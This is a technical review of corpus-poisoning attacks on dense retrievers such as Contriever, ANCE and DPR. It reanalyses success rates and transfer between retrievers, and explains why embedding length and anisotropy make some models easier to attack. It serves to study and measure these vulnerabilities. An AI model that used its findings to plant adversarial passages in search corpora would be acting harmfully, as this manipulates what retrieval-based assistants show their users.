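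The largest disagreement concerns Contriever-MS. One passage reached 48.4% of Natural Questions queries in the re-run, compared with a published rate of 0.5%. Li and colleagues suspect a typo and wrote to ask, but had received no reply. The re-run gave a higher rate for Contriever-MS in all six comparisons, including 95.3% instead of 34.9% for 50 passages on MS MARCO, so a typo in that one figure would not explain the rest. The published 80.9% for 50 passages on Natural Questions also fits Zhong and colleagues' separate test of passage length, where passages of 20 and 100 tokens gave similar rates. The two sets of experiments probably differed systematically, for example in the copy of the model or a setting in the code.

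In the re-run, 50 passages were retrieved for almost as many MS MARCO queries by Contriever-MS as by Contriever, whereas the original results suggested that training Contriever on labelled pairs made it much harder to attack. GASLITE also had success rates above 99% against both models for queries on one concept. DPR and ANCE were still much harder to attack than either Contriever model.

### Running time and the number of steps

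On an NVIDIA L40 graphics card, the original code took about four hours to produce a passage, and the centroid version took about 15 minutes. Li and colleagues explain that the original code spends most of its time accumulating gradients for each pair of query and passage. The centroid version takes about 0.06 seconds per step, or five minutes for 5,000 steps. The rest of the 15 minutes is presumably spent loading data, embedding the queries and clustering them.

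The tests with 50 passages had only one run of the original code because each passage takes four hours of computing. Running five seeds with five retrievers and two datasets would require 2,500 passages, or 10,000 hours. That is about 52 days on the eight graphics cards in Li and colleagues' server. The centroid version would need just over three days.

Faster steps also make longer searches practical. Li and colleagues attacked Contriever-MS on Natural Questions for up to 20,000 steps with five seeds, recording the success rate every 1,000 steps. More steps generally gave a higher rate. The gain was much larger with one passage than with 50, partly because 50 passages already succeed on about 95% of queries after 5,000 steps. Results at the usual limit of 5,000 steps therefore understate what an attacker could achieve with a single passage and a longer search. Different step limits also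 make papers harder to compare. Su and colleagues, for example, stopped at 2,000 steps (Li and colleagues give the figure as 3,000).

### Why the centroid version varied more

With one passage against Contriever on Natural Questions, the standard deviation between runs was 2.7 points for the original code and 19.9 for the centroid version. On Contriever-MS they were 1.3 and 21.2. Li and colleagues give two reasons: the starting passage is random, and their version uses a single gradient, while the original code sums the gradients from a batch of queries, which makes the search more stable.

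Neither reason is convincing. Both versions start from a random passage. The centroid's gradient equals the average of the separate gradients, so with the same starting passage, batches and token positions, the two versions should make the same replacements, except where rounding error breaks a near tie.

The average success rates also differ more than would be expected if both versions had the same objective. With ten passages against ANCE on Natural Questions, the centroid version succeeded on 22.2% of queries and the original code on 14.3%, with standard deviations of at most 0.5 percentage points. Averaging the query embeddings can only save time by itself, so the gains must have another cause, although Li and colleagues take them as evidence that averaging is highly effective.

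Batch size is one possible explanation for both the higher rates on ANCE and the larger variance on Contriever, but this is only a guess. Because of averaging, a large batch takes little more computation than a small one, and it represents the full set of queries more accurately, which could raise the average success rate. Large batches also change less from one step to the next, so the objective stays nearly constant and the search may stop at a local optimum that depends on where it started. The greater variation between small batches could help the search leave such an optimum. Running both programs on identical batches would test this explanation.

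A single bad run could also produce most of the variance. Four runs at about 83% and one at about 35% would give roughly the reported average and standard deviation for Contriever. For Contriever-MS, four runs at about 55% and one below 7% would fit. The published 0.5% may also come from a bad run, although that would not explain the low published rates with more passages.

The variance falls sharply when the attacker adds more passages. With ten passages on Natural Questions, the centroid version's standard deviation was 0.4 points for Contriever and 2.3 for Contriever-MS. A failed search then affects only one of the ten passages, and queries in that passage's group may still retrieve one of the others.

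### Optimising on the corpus instead of queries

Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who has no sample queries but can read part of the corpus. They clustered the corpus passages and optimised each adversarial passage to be similar to those in one cluster. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the attack reached an ASR@20 of more than 80% against Contriever and Contriever-MS on both ArguAna and FiQA. It had little effect on Dragon+ or either version of DPR.

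A poisoning rate of 0.01% means about one passage for ArguAna and six for FiQA. ArguAna suits this attack unusually well because its queries are arguments, like its documents. The queries average 193 words and the documents 167, so a passage that resembles the corpus probably resembles the queries too. FiQA's queries average 11 words, so the FiQA result is better evidence that an attacker does not need queries.

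### Two versions of the AGGD results

Su and colleagues changed their measure of success between versions of their paper. In the June 2024 version, an attack succeeds if the adversarial passage ranks in the top 1,000 results from the full corpus. The later version uses the top 20 of 10,000 sampled passages. For one AGGD passage against ANCE on Natural Questions, the success rate is 44.35% in the June version and 80.92% in the later one, with the same passage length, number of steps and number of candidates.

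The top 20 sounds like a stricter test than the top 1,000, but here it is easier. The full corpus has 2,681,468 passages, so each passage in the sample stands for about 268. If 20 sampled passages outscore the adversarial passage, the number in the full corpus that do so is about

$$20\times\frac{2{,}681{,}468}{10{,}000}\approx 5{,}363$$

The top 20 of the sample therefore corresponds on average to roughly the top 5,360 of the full corpus, but the exact cutoff depends on which passages are sampled. An adversarial passage ranked about 2,700th in the full corpus would almost always reach the sample's top 20, while one ranked about 8,000th would rarely do so.

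The same conversion puts all the published results for one passage against ANCE on a common scale:

| Test | Method | Equivalent rank in the full corpus | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20, full corpus (Zhong and colleagues) | HotFlip | 20 | 1.0% |
| Top 1 of 10,000 | AGGD | 268 | 16.4% |
| Top 1,000, full corpus (June 2024) | AGGD | 1,000 | 44.4% |
| Top 5 of 10,000 | AGGD | 1,341 | 49.6% |
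| Top 10 of 10,000 | AGGD | 2,681 | 66.4% |
| Top 20 of 10,000 | AGGD | 5,363 | 80.9% |
| Top 100 of 10,000 | AGGD | 26,815 | 98.2% |

The success rate rises steadily with the equivalent rank, and the June result matches the conversion's prediction. The increase from 44% to 81% therefore reflects an easier test, and there is no sign that the attack became stronger. Zhong and colleagues' 1.0% is not strictly comparable, because they used HotFlip with longer passages and more steps. But someone who reads only the first page of results would see few of the passages that count as successes in either version of the AGGD paper.

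The change of measure had little effect on AGGD's advantage over HotFlip on ANCE, which was 17.6 points on Natural Questions in June and 15.2 points later, but it reversed the order of the datasets. In June, the attack on ANCE had a higher success rate on Natural Questions (44.4%) than on MS MARCO (26.2%), and Su and colleagues suggested that MS MARCO was harder because its corpus was larger. With 10,000 passages from each corpus, the rate was higher on MS MARCO (93.6%) than on Natural Questions (80.9%), which supports their explanation.

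Corpus size may also explain a result that surprised them. In the June version, one passage made from MS MARCO queries reached 38% of NFCorpus queries on DPR-mul and 41% on DPR-nq, but only 2.9% of MS MARCO's own queries on each retriever. They counted the top 50 of NFCorpus's 3,633 documents, or 1.4% of the corpus. The top 1,000 of MS MARCO is 0.011% of that corpus, a share about 120 times smaller.

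The June version gives another reason to doubt the later results for ten passages. The later test was easier, so equally good passages should have scored higher on it, but the rates fell. Against ANCE on Natural Questions, ten AGGD passages reached 85.5% of queries in the June test and 82.1% in the later one. The rate for HotFlip fell from 73.6% to 63.5%.

### The number of MS MARCO queries

Zhong et al., Su et al. and Li et al. all list 6,980 test queries for MS MARCO, but many of their results suggest that they used only 43. The later AGGD results and the June version both contain multiples of 1/172, which is consistent with averaging four runs of 43 queries. The standard deviation of 1.01 points that recurs in the June version also fits, because four such runs give that value when the attack succeeds on one more query in one run than in each of the other three.

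The reproduction's five single-run rates for MS MARCO also fit 43 queries, since 97.7%, 95.3%, 25.6%, 11.6% and 4.7% equal 42, 41, 11, 5 and 2 out of 43. There are 1,001 possible percentages with one decimal place, and 43 queries can produce only 44 of them, so five matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. Zhong and colleagues' rates for ANCE and DPR-mul fit 43 queries, but their 0.1% for DPR-nq does not, because a single success out of 43 would be 2.3%.

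One possible source is the 2019 TREC Deep Learning Track, a shared evaluation with detailed relevance judgements for 43 MS MARCO queries. The code may have loaded that set instead of the larger one. No dataset table confirms this, so the figure of 43 is an inference.

If it is correct, the MS MARCO results are much less precise than they look. The table gives 95% confidence intervals calculated with Wilson's method, which suits small samples, for 43 queries and for 6,980:

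| Successes out of 43 | Success rate | Interval with 43 queries | Interval with 6,980 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7% | 1–15% | 4.2–5.2% |
| 5 | 11.6% | 5–24% | 10.9–12.4% |
| 11 | 25.6% | 15–40% | 24.6–26.6% |
| 41 | 95.3% | 85–99% | 94.8–95.8% |

These intervals cover only the choice of queries, and differences between seeds add to the uncertainty. The rise on DPR-mul from a published 16.3% to 25.6% in the re-run would then be a difference of four queries, which could easily be chance. The matching 11.6% on ANCE would mean only that the attack succeeded on five queries both times. The gap on Contriever-MS, from 15 successes in the published results to 41 in the re-run, is too large to explain by chance. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested their attack for arbitrary queries on about 7,000 MS MARCO queries, so their rates do not depend on so few queries.

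### Scoring tokens or scoring text

A passage's tokens can change when the retriever tokenises its text, as in the earlier example of "foot" and "ball". When two tokens merge, every later token moves one position earlier, and the encoder may give the passage a quite different embedding.

According to Ben-Tov and Sharif, Zhong and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the tokens themselves. This matters for some of the passages that Li and colleagues print. One begins with a fragment that BERT's tokeniser uses only to continue a word, so no text could produce that sequence. Another contains the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of an input, which a search system might or might not recognise in submitted text, depending on how its tokeniser is set up.

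In the test with one known query, HotFlip's success rate varied greatly between retrievers. Its passages reached the top ten for every query on MiniLM, ANCE, Arctic and aMPNet, but for only 49% of queries on Contriever, 35% on E5 and 27% on GTR-T5. On Contriever, their average similarity to the query was 1.32, compared with 1.41 for passages that merely repeated the query and 3.45 for GASLITE's passages. Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute HotFlip's poor results in this test mainly to changed tokens.

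The conversion to text probably also explains part of the gap between two HotFlip results for broad attacks on Contriever using MS MARCO. Zhong and colleagues reported a success rate of 98.6%, and Ben-Tov and Sharif reported 4.4%. How much of the gap is due to the conversion is unknown, because the second test also required a fixed message and a place in the top 10 instead of the top 20. Rerunning the original code can't resolve this, because the re-run would repeat any assumption about tokens in the code.

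### What a comparable result has to state

To compare two success rates, a reader needs to know k, the size of the corpus, the number of adversarial passages, the number of test queries, whether the researchers scored text or tokens, and how much the results varied between seeds. For the re-run against ANCE, a full statement would be an ASR@20 of 1.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points over five seeds, for 3,452 test queries and one adversarial passage, presumably scored as tokens, among 2,681,468 genuine ones. If researchers also published the best rank that an adversarial passage reached for each query, readers could calculate the success rate for any k.

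## Tests of transfer from one retriever to another

Nearly all the success rates so far come from tests in which the attacker optimised passages on the same retriever that later did the search. In practice the attacker may not have that retriever, because a company can train its own model, or fine-tune a public one, and keep the weights secret. The attacker could still optimise passages on a public retriever and hope that the secret one also ranks them highly. Zhong and colleagues describe this as a common strategy against real systems with unknown weights, and it has worked against image classifiers and chatbots.

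A test of cross-retriever transfer needs a source retriever and a target retriever. Researchers optimise passages using only the source, add the resulting text to the corpus, embed the whole corpus with the target, and measure the attack success rate (ASR) on the target.

Gradient-optimised passages have failed nearly all of these tests.

### Results with HotFlip

Zhong and colleagues found that attacks rarely transferred between similar models, with success rates below 0.5% in cases such as Contriever to Contriever-MS, and never transferred between model families. They concluded that an attacker would struggle to use transfer against a retriever with unknown weights. The Contriever-MS result needs some caution, because the paper's white-box success rates for that model are far below those in the later re-run, and whatever caused the discrepancy could also have affected the transfer test.

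In a larger test from 2025, Li and colleagues added TAS-B and Dragon+ to the same five retrievers and measured transfer from each of the seven to every other, for 42 pairs in total. They generated 10 and 50 passages from Natural Questions queries, using both the original code and their faster centroid version. Most of the transfer rates were 0.0%, and the few exceptions were minimal. By comparison, 50 passages made for Contriever succeed on about 99% of queries when used against Contriever itself.

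Li and colleagues report the same conclusion for MS MARCO without giving the rates. Their other results suggest that the MS MARCO test had only 43 queries. If so, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because even zero successes would be compatible with a true rate as high as 8%.

### Related models as a partial exception

The GASLITE paper tested the attack's passages on all nine of its retrievers in each of the three settings: a known query, one concept and arbitrary queries. Transfer was again limited, but some passages carried over between closely related models, namely Contriever and Contriever-MS, aMPNet and mMPNet, and E5 and Arctic.

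The aMPNet and mMPNet pair is the most informative because it shows that a common pretrained model can be enough for some transfer, even when two retrievers use different similarity measures and combine token vectors differently.

Transfer was weaker when the passages had to work for a wide range of queries. This helps to reconcile the GASLITE results with the near-total failure of transfer that Zhong and colleagues found between the two Contriever models, because their passages targeted arbitrary queries. A passage aimed at one concept is also relevant to queries about that concept, since its fixed statement usually names it. But this relevance cannot be the main cause of the transfer, because unrelated retrievers mostly ranked the passages low despite the same statement.

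This exception is small but matters to an attacker, because a company that fine-tunes a public model on its own data ends up with a model closely related to one that anyone can download. Keeping the fine-tuned weights secret may therefore protect less against an attack on a single topic than the HotFlip results imply.

### Retrievers built on language models

The most recent test covers eight retrievers, six of them built on large language models. In 2026, Li and colleagues optimised 50 HotFlip passages on each retriever and added them to the corpora searched by the other seven, using three datasets and five random seeds. The ASR@20 was below 1% in all 168 combinations of source, target and dataset.

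Transferred passages worked no better against Contriever than against the other retrievers. Passages optimised against Contriever itself succeeded on 89% to 99% of queries, but it almost never retrieved passages optimised against other models, so a retriever that is easy to attack directly is evidently not always easy to attack by transfer.

The table gives the success rates, in percent, of the same sets of 50 passages against the retrievers they were optimised on. Qwen3, Linq and GTE are general-purpose models, while ReasonIR, DIVER and ReasonEmbed specialise in queries that require reasoning. GTE is a different model from GTE-ModernBERT. BGE-M3 is an older-style encoder, like Contriever.

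| Source retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8 | 89.3 | 99.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2 | 6.1 | 55.0 |
| DIVER | 20.7 | 8.4 | 13.5 |
| Linq | 14.8 | 0.7 | 43.8 |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9 | 10.1 | 24.1 |
| Qwen3 | 5.2 | 0.3 | 11.0 |
| ReasonIR | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| GTE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Some of the 168 combinations cannot be used to test transfer, because the passages failed even on the retriever they were optimised against. None of the passages optimised against GTE reached the top 20 on GTE itself, so there was little reason to expect them to succeed on other retrievers. In 49 combinations, the success rate on the source retriever was below 1%. But in 91 combinations it was at least 10%, and transfer failed in those too. Weak source passages therefore explain some, but not most, of the pattern.

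### What a rate near zero can hide

ASR@20 treats a passage at rank 21 the same as one at rank two million, so a transferred passage could rise far in the target retriever's ranking and still count as a failure.

Ordinary text provides a useful comparison. Suppose that someone adds 50 genuine passages, drawn at random from the same source as the corpus, to a corpus of $N$ passages. They make up $50/(N+50)$ of the enlarged corpus, so each place in the top 20 has that chance of going to one of them. The expected ASR@20 is about

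$$1-\left(1-\frac{50}{N+50}\right)^{20}$$

For Natural Questions this comes to 0.04%, or one or two of the 3,452 test queries. A transfer rate of 0.0% is therefore close to the rate expected for random genuine passages. It does not show whether the adversarial passages rank near the bottom of the corpus or have risen to, say, the top 1%, around rank 27,000. The 2026 result is compatible with even more transfer, because a rate just under 1% would be about 27 times the rate for random passages.

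A search user would never see a passage at rank 27,000, so this uncertainty hardly affects the practical conclusion about these passages. But it matters for predicting what a stronger attack could do, because a passage ranked in the top 1% would need a smaller improvement than one near the bottom.

NFCorpus has only 3,633 documents, so by the formula, fifty ordinary medical documents would reach the top 20 for about 24% of the queries without any optimisation. A transfer rate of 0.0% is therefore much stronger evidence of failure on NFCorpus than on Natural Questions.

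*Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), includes this test. They optimised 50 HotFlip passages on GTR-base (called GTR-T5 in the GASLITE tests). The passages succeeded on 71.2% of NFCorpus queries with GTR-base itself and on 0.0% with ANCE, DPR-nq or BM25. If the passages had scored only as high with those retrievers as an average medical document, they would have reached the top 20 many times, so the cut-off did not hide a useful gain in rank in this test.

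### Why the passages fail on other retrievers

Li and colleagues speculate that HotFlip relies heavily on the source retriever's gradients and that retrievers have different token embeddings. Their experiments do not separate these two possible causes.

Different token embeddings cannot fully explain the poor transfer. The target retriever reads the passage as text and looks up its own embedding for each token, and two retrievers can rank ordinary passages similarly even if their token embeddings are unrelated. Contriever-MS started as a copy of Contriever, so their token embeddings are presumably still very similar, yet passages for arbitrary queries hardly transfer between them.

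Differences between tokenisers do not fully explain the poor transfer either. Of the seven retrievers in the 2025 test, all except ANCE use BERT's tokeniser, so 30 of the 42 source-target pairs split text into the same tokens. Among the newer models, the Qwen3 retriever and ReasonEmbed are both built on the Qwen3 language model, yet transfer between them stayed below 1%. A different tokeniser probably does reduce transfer further, because HotFlip passages are full of word fragments, which the target may split at different points. GASLITE checks that a passage survives conversion to text, but only with the source retriever's tokeniser.

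The similarity measure affects transfer between some pairs of retrievers. Passages made for Contriever can get much of their score from long embeddings, but the six retrievers built on language models use cosine similarity, which ignores length. The high success rates against Contriever itself therefore overstate how much could have transferred to those models. But transfer also failed in the 2025 test, where all seven retrievers used the dot product.

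Overfitting to the source retriever explains the evidence better. Different retrievers are trained on similar pairs of queries and relevant passages, which leads them to score ordinary text similarly, but not strings that nobody would write. The search tries hundreds of thousands of such strings and keeps those that the source retriever happens to score highly.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Measure every passage's score as its distance from the retriever's average, and split it into a part $c$ that both retrievers share and a part that is peculiar to each, $u$ for the source and $v$ for the target:

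$$s=c+u,\qquad t=c+v$$

If the three parts are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and $u$ and $v$ have the same spread, the expected score on the target is

$$\mathbb{E}[t\mid s]=\frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_u^2}\,s$$

where $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_u$ are the standard deviations of the shared and peculiar parts. Suppose that for ordinary text the peculiar part varies half as much as the shared part. A passage that scores 10 on the source should then score about 8 on the target. If for gibberish the peculiar part varies three times as much as the shared part, the expected score is only 1. With a threshold of 6 for the target's top 20, the ordinary passage would probably get in and the gibberish almost certainly would not.

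The figures are invented and real scores are less regular, but the model explains several of the results. Related retrievers share some peculiarities, so $u$ and $v$ are not independent and a passage keeps more of its score when it is transferred. The model also explains why Contriever fails to retrieve passages optimised against other retrievers. The strings that exploit Contriever are peculiar to it, so a search on another retriever would find them only by chance.

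The model explains the results for the two Contriever retrievers less well. Passages optimised against Contriever usually outscore genuine ones by a wide margin, so they should survive a moderate loss of score, and fine-tuning would have to change the retriever's response to them considerably to make them fail. Li and colleagues mention differences in architecture, training and the geometry of the embedding space as possible causes of failed transfer, but no experiment has varied one of these while holding the others constant.

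Any method that searches for high scores on a single retriever can overfit to that retriever, whether or not it uses gradients. The risk may be lower if the search stays close to ordinary words.

### Passages made without gradients

Wang and colleagues compared HotFlip with two methods that do not need the retriever's gradients. Vec2Text is a model that reconstructs a text from its embedding. Its developers made it to study how much of a text an embedding reveals, but an attacker can give it a query centroid and use its output as an adversarial passage. Wang and colleagues' own method, DIGA, is a genetic algorithm. It starts from words that are distinctive in the corpus, combines and alters the most successful passages, and tends to keep the words that seem most important.

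DIGA relies on the observation that dense retrievers are more sensitive to which words a sentence contains than to their order. Shuffling the words of a sentence, or even reversing them, barely changes its similarity to the original. Deleting a word can change the similarity a lot, depending on the word. In "Which animal is the fastest?", removing "animal" or "fastest" has a large effect, while removing "is" or "the" has a small one.

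The table gives the ASR@20 in percent for 50 passages that each method produced for GTR-base on NFCorpus:

| Method | GTR-base (source) | ANCE | DPR-nq | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 71.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Vec2Text | 38.7 | 9.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| DIGA | 44.3 | 7.3 | 0.4 | 2.9 |

HotFlip was the most successful method against the retriever it was optimised on, but the least successful against every other retriever. Wang and colleagues reduced its search to 500 steps with 50 candidates each, a twentieth of the candidates that the original attack scores, so an unusually long search does not explain its failure to transfer. Of the gradient-free methods, Vec2Text kept about a quarter of its success on ANCE and DIGA about a sixth, but both kept almost none on DPR-nq.

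Both methods did considerably worse on ANCE than unoptimised text would be expected to do, since fifty ordinary medical documents would reach the top 20 for about 24% of NFCorpus queries. The results show that some passages transfer to another retriever better than HotFlip's, but not that optimising on a retriever other than the target gives an attacker any advantage over writing normally about the subject.

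NFCorpus has only 323 test queries, so DIGA's 2.9% on BM25 is about nine queries and Vec2Text's 1.5% is about five. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe DIGA's transfer to BM25 as excellent. On ANCE, the two methods differ by about six queries, too few to establish which transfers better.

Their explanation for the BM25 result is still convincing. DIGA's passages tend to contain important words from the queries, which raises their BM25 scores. Dense retrievers also learn that passages sharing distinctive words with a query are often relevant, so this part of a passage's score should carry over from one retriever to another. Vec2Text was trained on 5 million passages from the Natural Questions corpus, so it tends to write natural language about the subject of the queries, and retrievers' scores are most similar for ordinary text on a subject. In the model above, both methods produce passages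 with a larger shared part.

Because DIGA's passages depend on query words, they transfer poorly to other datasets. When Wang and colleagues tested them on another dataset, still using GTR-base as the retriever, the success rate never exceeded 1.8%. HotFlip's passages for Contriever show the opposite pattern, working on many datasets but only one retriever. This contrast would be expected if DIGA exploits the subject matter and HotFlip exploits the model, but it is only suggestive because the two tests used different retrievers.

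### Attacks that use the target's own embeddings

Papers often describe both transfer and DIGA as black-box attacks, although they assume different access. In a transfer attack, the attacker learns nothing from the target retriever. DIGA needs no gradients or weights, but it needs the retriever's embeddings, because it scores each trial passage by how similar its embedding is to the query centroid. An attacker could get these embeddings from a provider that sells access to an embedding model, but not from a search box that returns only a list of results.

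The results from Wang and colleagues show how much this access helps the attack. The next table gives their ASR@20, in percent, for 50 passages when GTR-base both supplies the embeddings and does the search. The last column gives the expected rate for 50 random genuine passages, calculated from the formula above.

| Dataset | HotFlip (with gradients) | Vec2Text | DIGA | Random genuine passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
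| Natural Questions | 9.6 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 0.04 |
| FiQA | 25.2 | 11.9 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| SCIDOCS | 14.3 | 26.5 | 20.3 | 3.8 |
| NFCorpus | 71.2 | 38.7 | 44.3 | 24 |

DIGA achieved more than half of HotFlip's success rate on three of the four datasets without using gradients, and on SCIDOCS it did better than HotFlip. All the rates are well above those for random passages. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore offers much less protection if the attacker can obtain embeddings from that model.

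The comparison favours DIGA because Wang and colleagues shortened HotFlip's search to save time, though HotFlip still took 6.5 to 9.3 times as long. The SCIDOCS rates were measured on the same queries used to optimise the attacks, since that dataset has no separate training set. Some of the rates are also uncertain, because Wang and colleagues report different figures for what appear to be the same experiments. In their test across datasets, DIGA's rate on SCIDOCS is 30.1% instead of 20.3%, and Vec2Text's rate on Natural Questions is 8.1% instead of 4.3%.

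DIGA also needs many embeddings. With the published settings, it evaluates up to about 20,000 trial passages for each passage it produces, so a set of 50 would take roughly a million requests. A provider might notice that many requests, though an attacker could spread them over time. Vec2Text needs few requests once trained, but training it requires a large collection of texts and their embeddings from that particular retriever.

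An attacker could also use the gradients of a surrogate, a model trained to imitate the target's outputs, to optimise passages and then submit them to the real system. Li and colleagues did not test this, partly because training good surrogates for several large models would be expensive. They also point out that a poor surrogate would make a retriever look safer than it is, since an attack might fail only because the imitation was bad. They regard surrogates as an open threat and warn that their near-zero transfer rates do not show that black-box attacks in general are harmless.

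It is unknown how closely the imitation would have to match the target retriever. The GASLITE results suggest that a model with the same pretrained ancestor may sometimes be close enough when the attack targets a single topic. For arbitrary queries, even Contriever and Contriever-MS were too different. None of these studies optimised passages against several retrievers at once, so the low transfer rates apply only to passages optimised against one retriever.

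## Measurements of embedding space: why some retrievers are easier to attack

The same attack can succeed on nearly every query with one retriever and almost none with another. Researchers have looked for the cause in the embedding space, mainly by measuring how long an adversarial passage's embedding vector can become and how widely a model's embeddings spread across directions.

### Long embeddings under the dot product

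For a given query, the length of the query embedding multiplies every passage's score equally, so it has no effect on the ranking. Under the dot product, passages therefore rank by their own length times the cosine of their angle to the query. An adversarial passage $a$ outscores a genuine passage $g$ when

$$\cos\theta_a>\frac{\lVert E_P(g)\rVert}{\lVert E_P(a)\rVert}\cos\theta_g$$

In their 2025 paper, Li and colleagues measured these lengths for two retrievers on ArguAna. The last column of the table applies the formula to a genuine passage of average length whose cosine with the query is 0.80, an angle of 37 degrees:

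| Retriever | Average length, genuine passages | Average length, adversarial passages | Ratio | Cosine needed to match the genuine passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 1.69 | 8.51 | 5.04 | 0.16 |
| Dragon+ | 65.65 | 70.87 | 1.08 | 0.74 |

Dragon+'s embeddings are longer overall, but length affects the ranking only through the ratio of the adversarial embedding's length to the genuine one's. An adversarial passage can match the genuine passage's score at 81 degrees from the query on Contriever, but must come within 42 degrees on Dragon+.

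Li and colleagues think the small increase in length contributes to Dragon+'s robustness, but they describe the link between length and robustness as intuitive and leave it for later work. Their measurements cover one dataset, and the passages came from the attack that imitates the corpus and uses no queries.

Ben-Tov and Sharif provide more direct evidence because they changed the length of the embeddings while keeping the retriever the same. When they penalised long embeddings in an attack on Contriever-MS, the success rate fell considerably once the lengths were within the range of genuine passages.

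Ben-Tov and Sharif also argue that, in theory, a long enough embedding would be retrieved for any query. This is true only for queries less than 90 degrees away, because beyond that the cosine is negative and extra length lowers the score. The encoder must also be able to produce such an embedding. ANCE's last step is layer normalisation, which rescales the 768 numbers to have an average of zero and a variance of one, giving a length of √768, or about 27.7. A learned adjustment to each number can then change the length somewhat, but the attacker has little room to increase it. ANCE therefore behaves much like a cosine model, although it uses the dot product. Ben-Tov and Sharif do not know what allows such long embeddings in Contriever or prevents them in mMPNet.

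### Dot-product and cosine models compared

Ben-Tov and Sharif conclude that dot-product models are more vulnerable than cosine models. Their averages support this only because of the two Contriever models:

| Average ASR@10 for queries on one concept | 1 passage | 10 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Four dot-product models | 63.3% | 79.1% |
| ANCE and mMPNet only | 27.0% | 58.3% |
| Five cosine models | 25.7% | 51.7% |

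Without Contriever and Contriever-MS, the gap shrinks from 38 points to about one with a single passage, and from 27 points to less than seven with ten passages. The earlier HotFlip tests also contradict a simple rule that dot-product retrievers are easier to attack, since DPR uses the dot product and was among the hardest.

The two retrievers built on MPNet are the closest thing to a controlled comparison. With one passage, GASLITE reached 24.7% of queries on mMPNet, the dot-product model, and 5.0% on aMPNet. But mMPNet also takes its embedding from a special opening token, while aMPNet averages over all tokens, and the two were trained differently after pretraining. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

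The dot product gives the attacker an extra way to raise a score, and some encoders make this exploitable. This does not mean that dot-product models are generally easier to attack.

### Embeddings that point in similar directions

Cosine similarity ignores embedding length, so length can't explain why some cosine models are easier to attack than others. Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest the cause is anisotropy, the concentration of a model's embeddings in a narrow range of directions. If 768-dimensional embeddings pointed in random directions, the cosine between two of them would average zero and typically differ from it by about 1/√768, or 0.04. On E5, the cosine between queries and unrelated statements averages 0.69.

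ANCE is a clear example of such a space. In the test with one known query, the unrelated fixed statement alone scored 698 on average. Adding a copy of the query after the statement raised the score to 710, and adding GASLITE's optimised text instead raised it to 719. The optimised passage was the top result for all 50 queries, although it scored only 3% higher than the statement alone. If the learned adjustment leaves every embedding with a length of 27.7, the statement is about 25 degrees from the query and the optimised passage about 21 degrees.

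The high scores do not by themselves make an attack easier, because genuine passages have them too. Let $m$ be the average embedding of all passages and $r_p$ the difference between passage $p$'s embedding and that average. The score is then

$$E_Q(q)^{\top}E_P(p)=E_Q(q)^{\top}m+E_Q(q)^{\top}r_p$$

The first term is the same for every passage, so it cannot change the ranking. A large first term could therefore raise a model's average similarity between texts without making the model easier to attack.

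Concentration among the queries does affect the ranking. If $n$ is the average query embedding and $r_q$ is query $q$'s difference from it, the remaining term splits again:

$$E_Q(q)^{\top}r_p=n^{\top}r_p+r_q^{\top}r_p$$

The term $n^{\top}r_p$ adds the same amount to a passage's score on every query. This shared gain can be large when the queries point in similar directions, because $n$ is then long. A longer passage embedding also raises the score on every query with which it has a positive cosine, which in a concentrated space is nearly all of them.

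The size of the effect can be estimated for cosine models. If the average cosine between two queries is $\rho$, the centroid of a large set of queries has a length of about $\sqrt{\rho}$, which is also the highest average cosine that one passage can have with them. The published figures compare queries with unrelated statements instead of with each other. Using those as a rough substitute gives:

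| | E5 | MiniLM |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine with an unrelated statement | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Highest possible average for one passage, $\sqrt{\rho}$ | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| Average cosine when the passage copies the query | 0.88 | 0.62 |

On E5, a passage embedded at the centre of all queries scores about 73% of the way from an irrelevant text to one that contains the query itself, compared with about 18% on MiniLM. Anisotropy therefore gives the attacker an advantage on E5, but the central passage still scores lower than good matches, which helps explain why attacking arbitrary queries takes many passages.

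### Hubness

High-dimensional data often shows hubness, meaning that a few vectors are among the nearest neighbours of a great many others. A passage close to many queries is such a hub, and Ben-Tov and Sharif point out that maximising average similarity to queries amounts to searching for one.

The average MS MARCO passage appears in the top ten for 0.008 test queries, since about 7,000 queries with ten results each give 70,000 places shared among 8.84 million passages. In the attack on arbitrary queries with 100 passages, each adversarial passage accounted on average for about 65 queries on Contriever, more than 8,000 times the corpus average. On aMPNet, where the attack was least successful, each accounted for about 0.35 queries, still 44 times the corpus average. However, this average is a weak basis for comparison because some genuine passages are hubs too.

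### How well anisotropy predicts success

Ben-Tov and Sharif report that anisotropy correlates with attack success, and hypothesise that it makes a retriever easier to attack. The pattern is weaker when the average cosine with an unrelated statement serves as the measure of anisotropy:

| Cosine model | Average cosine with an unrelated statement | ASR@10, one concept, 1 passage |
|---|---|---|
| E5 | 0.69 | 42.6% |
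| GTR-T5 | 0.40 | 17.0% |
| Arctic | 0.17 | 51.4% |
| MiniLM | 0.02 | 12.4% |
| aMPNet | 0.00 | 5.0% |

The correlation across these five models is 0.52, which could easily arise by chance. Arctic is the main exception, with a fairly low cosine and the highest success rate. Ben-Tov and Sharif measure anisotropy by the similarity of random pairs of texts, and Arctic may score differently on that measure. With only five models, though, a single model can change the result considerably.

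Some of the models are also related. Arctic is a further-trained version of E5, and both are easy to attack. MiniLM and aMPNet belong to the same series, were trained on largely the same data, and are both hard to attack. The five models therefore amount to about three independent data points, and a difference in training could cause both the geometry and the success rates.

In 2026, Li and colleagues tested the idea on seven other cosine models, namely BGE-M3 and the six retrievers built on large language models. They measured the average cosine similarity over 100,000 random pairs of corpus passages and compared it with HotFlip's success. They left out Contriever-MS because its long adversarial embeddings would have distorted the comparison. On MS MARCO the correlation was 0.91 (p < 0.01).

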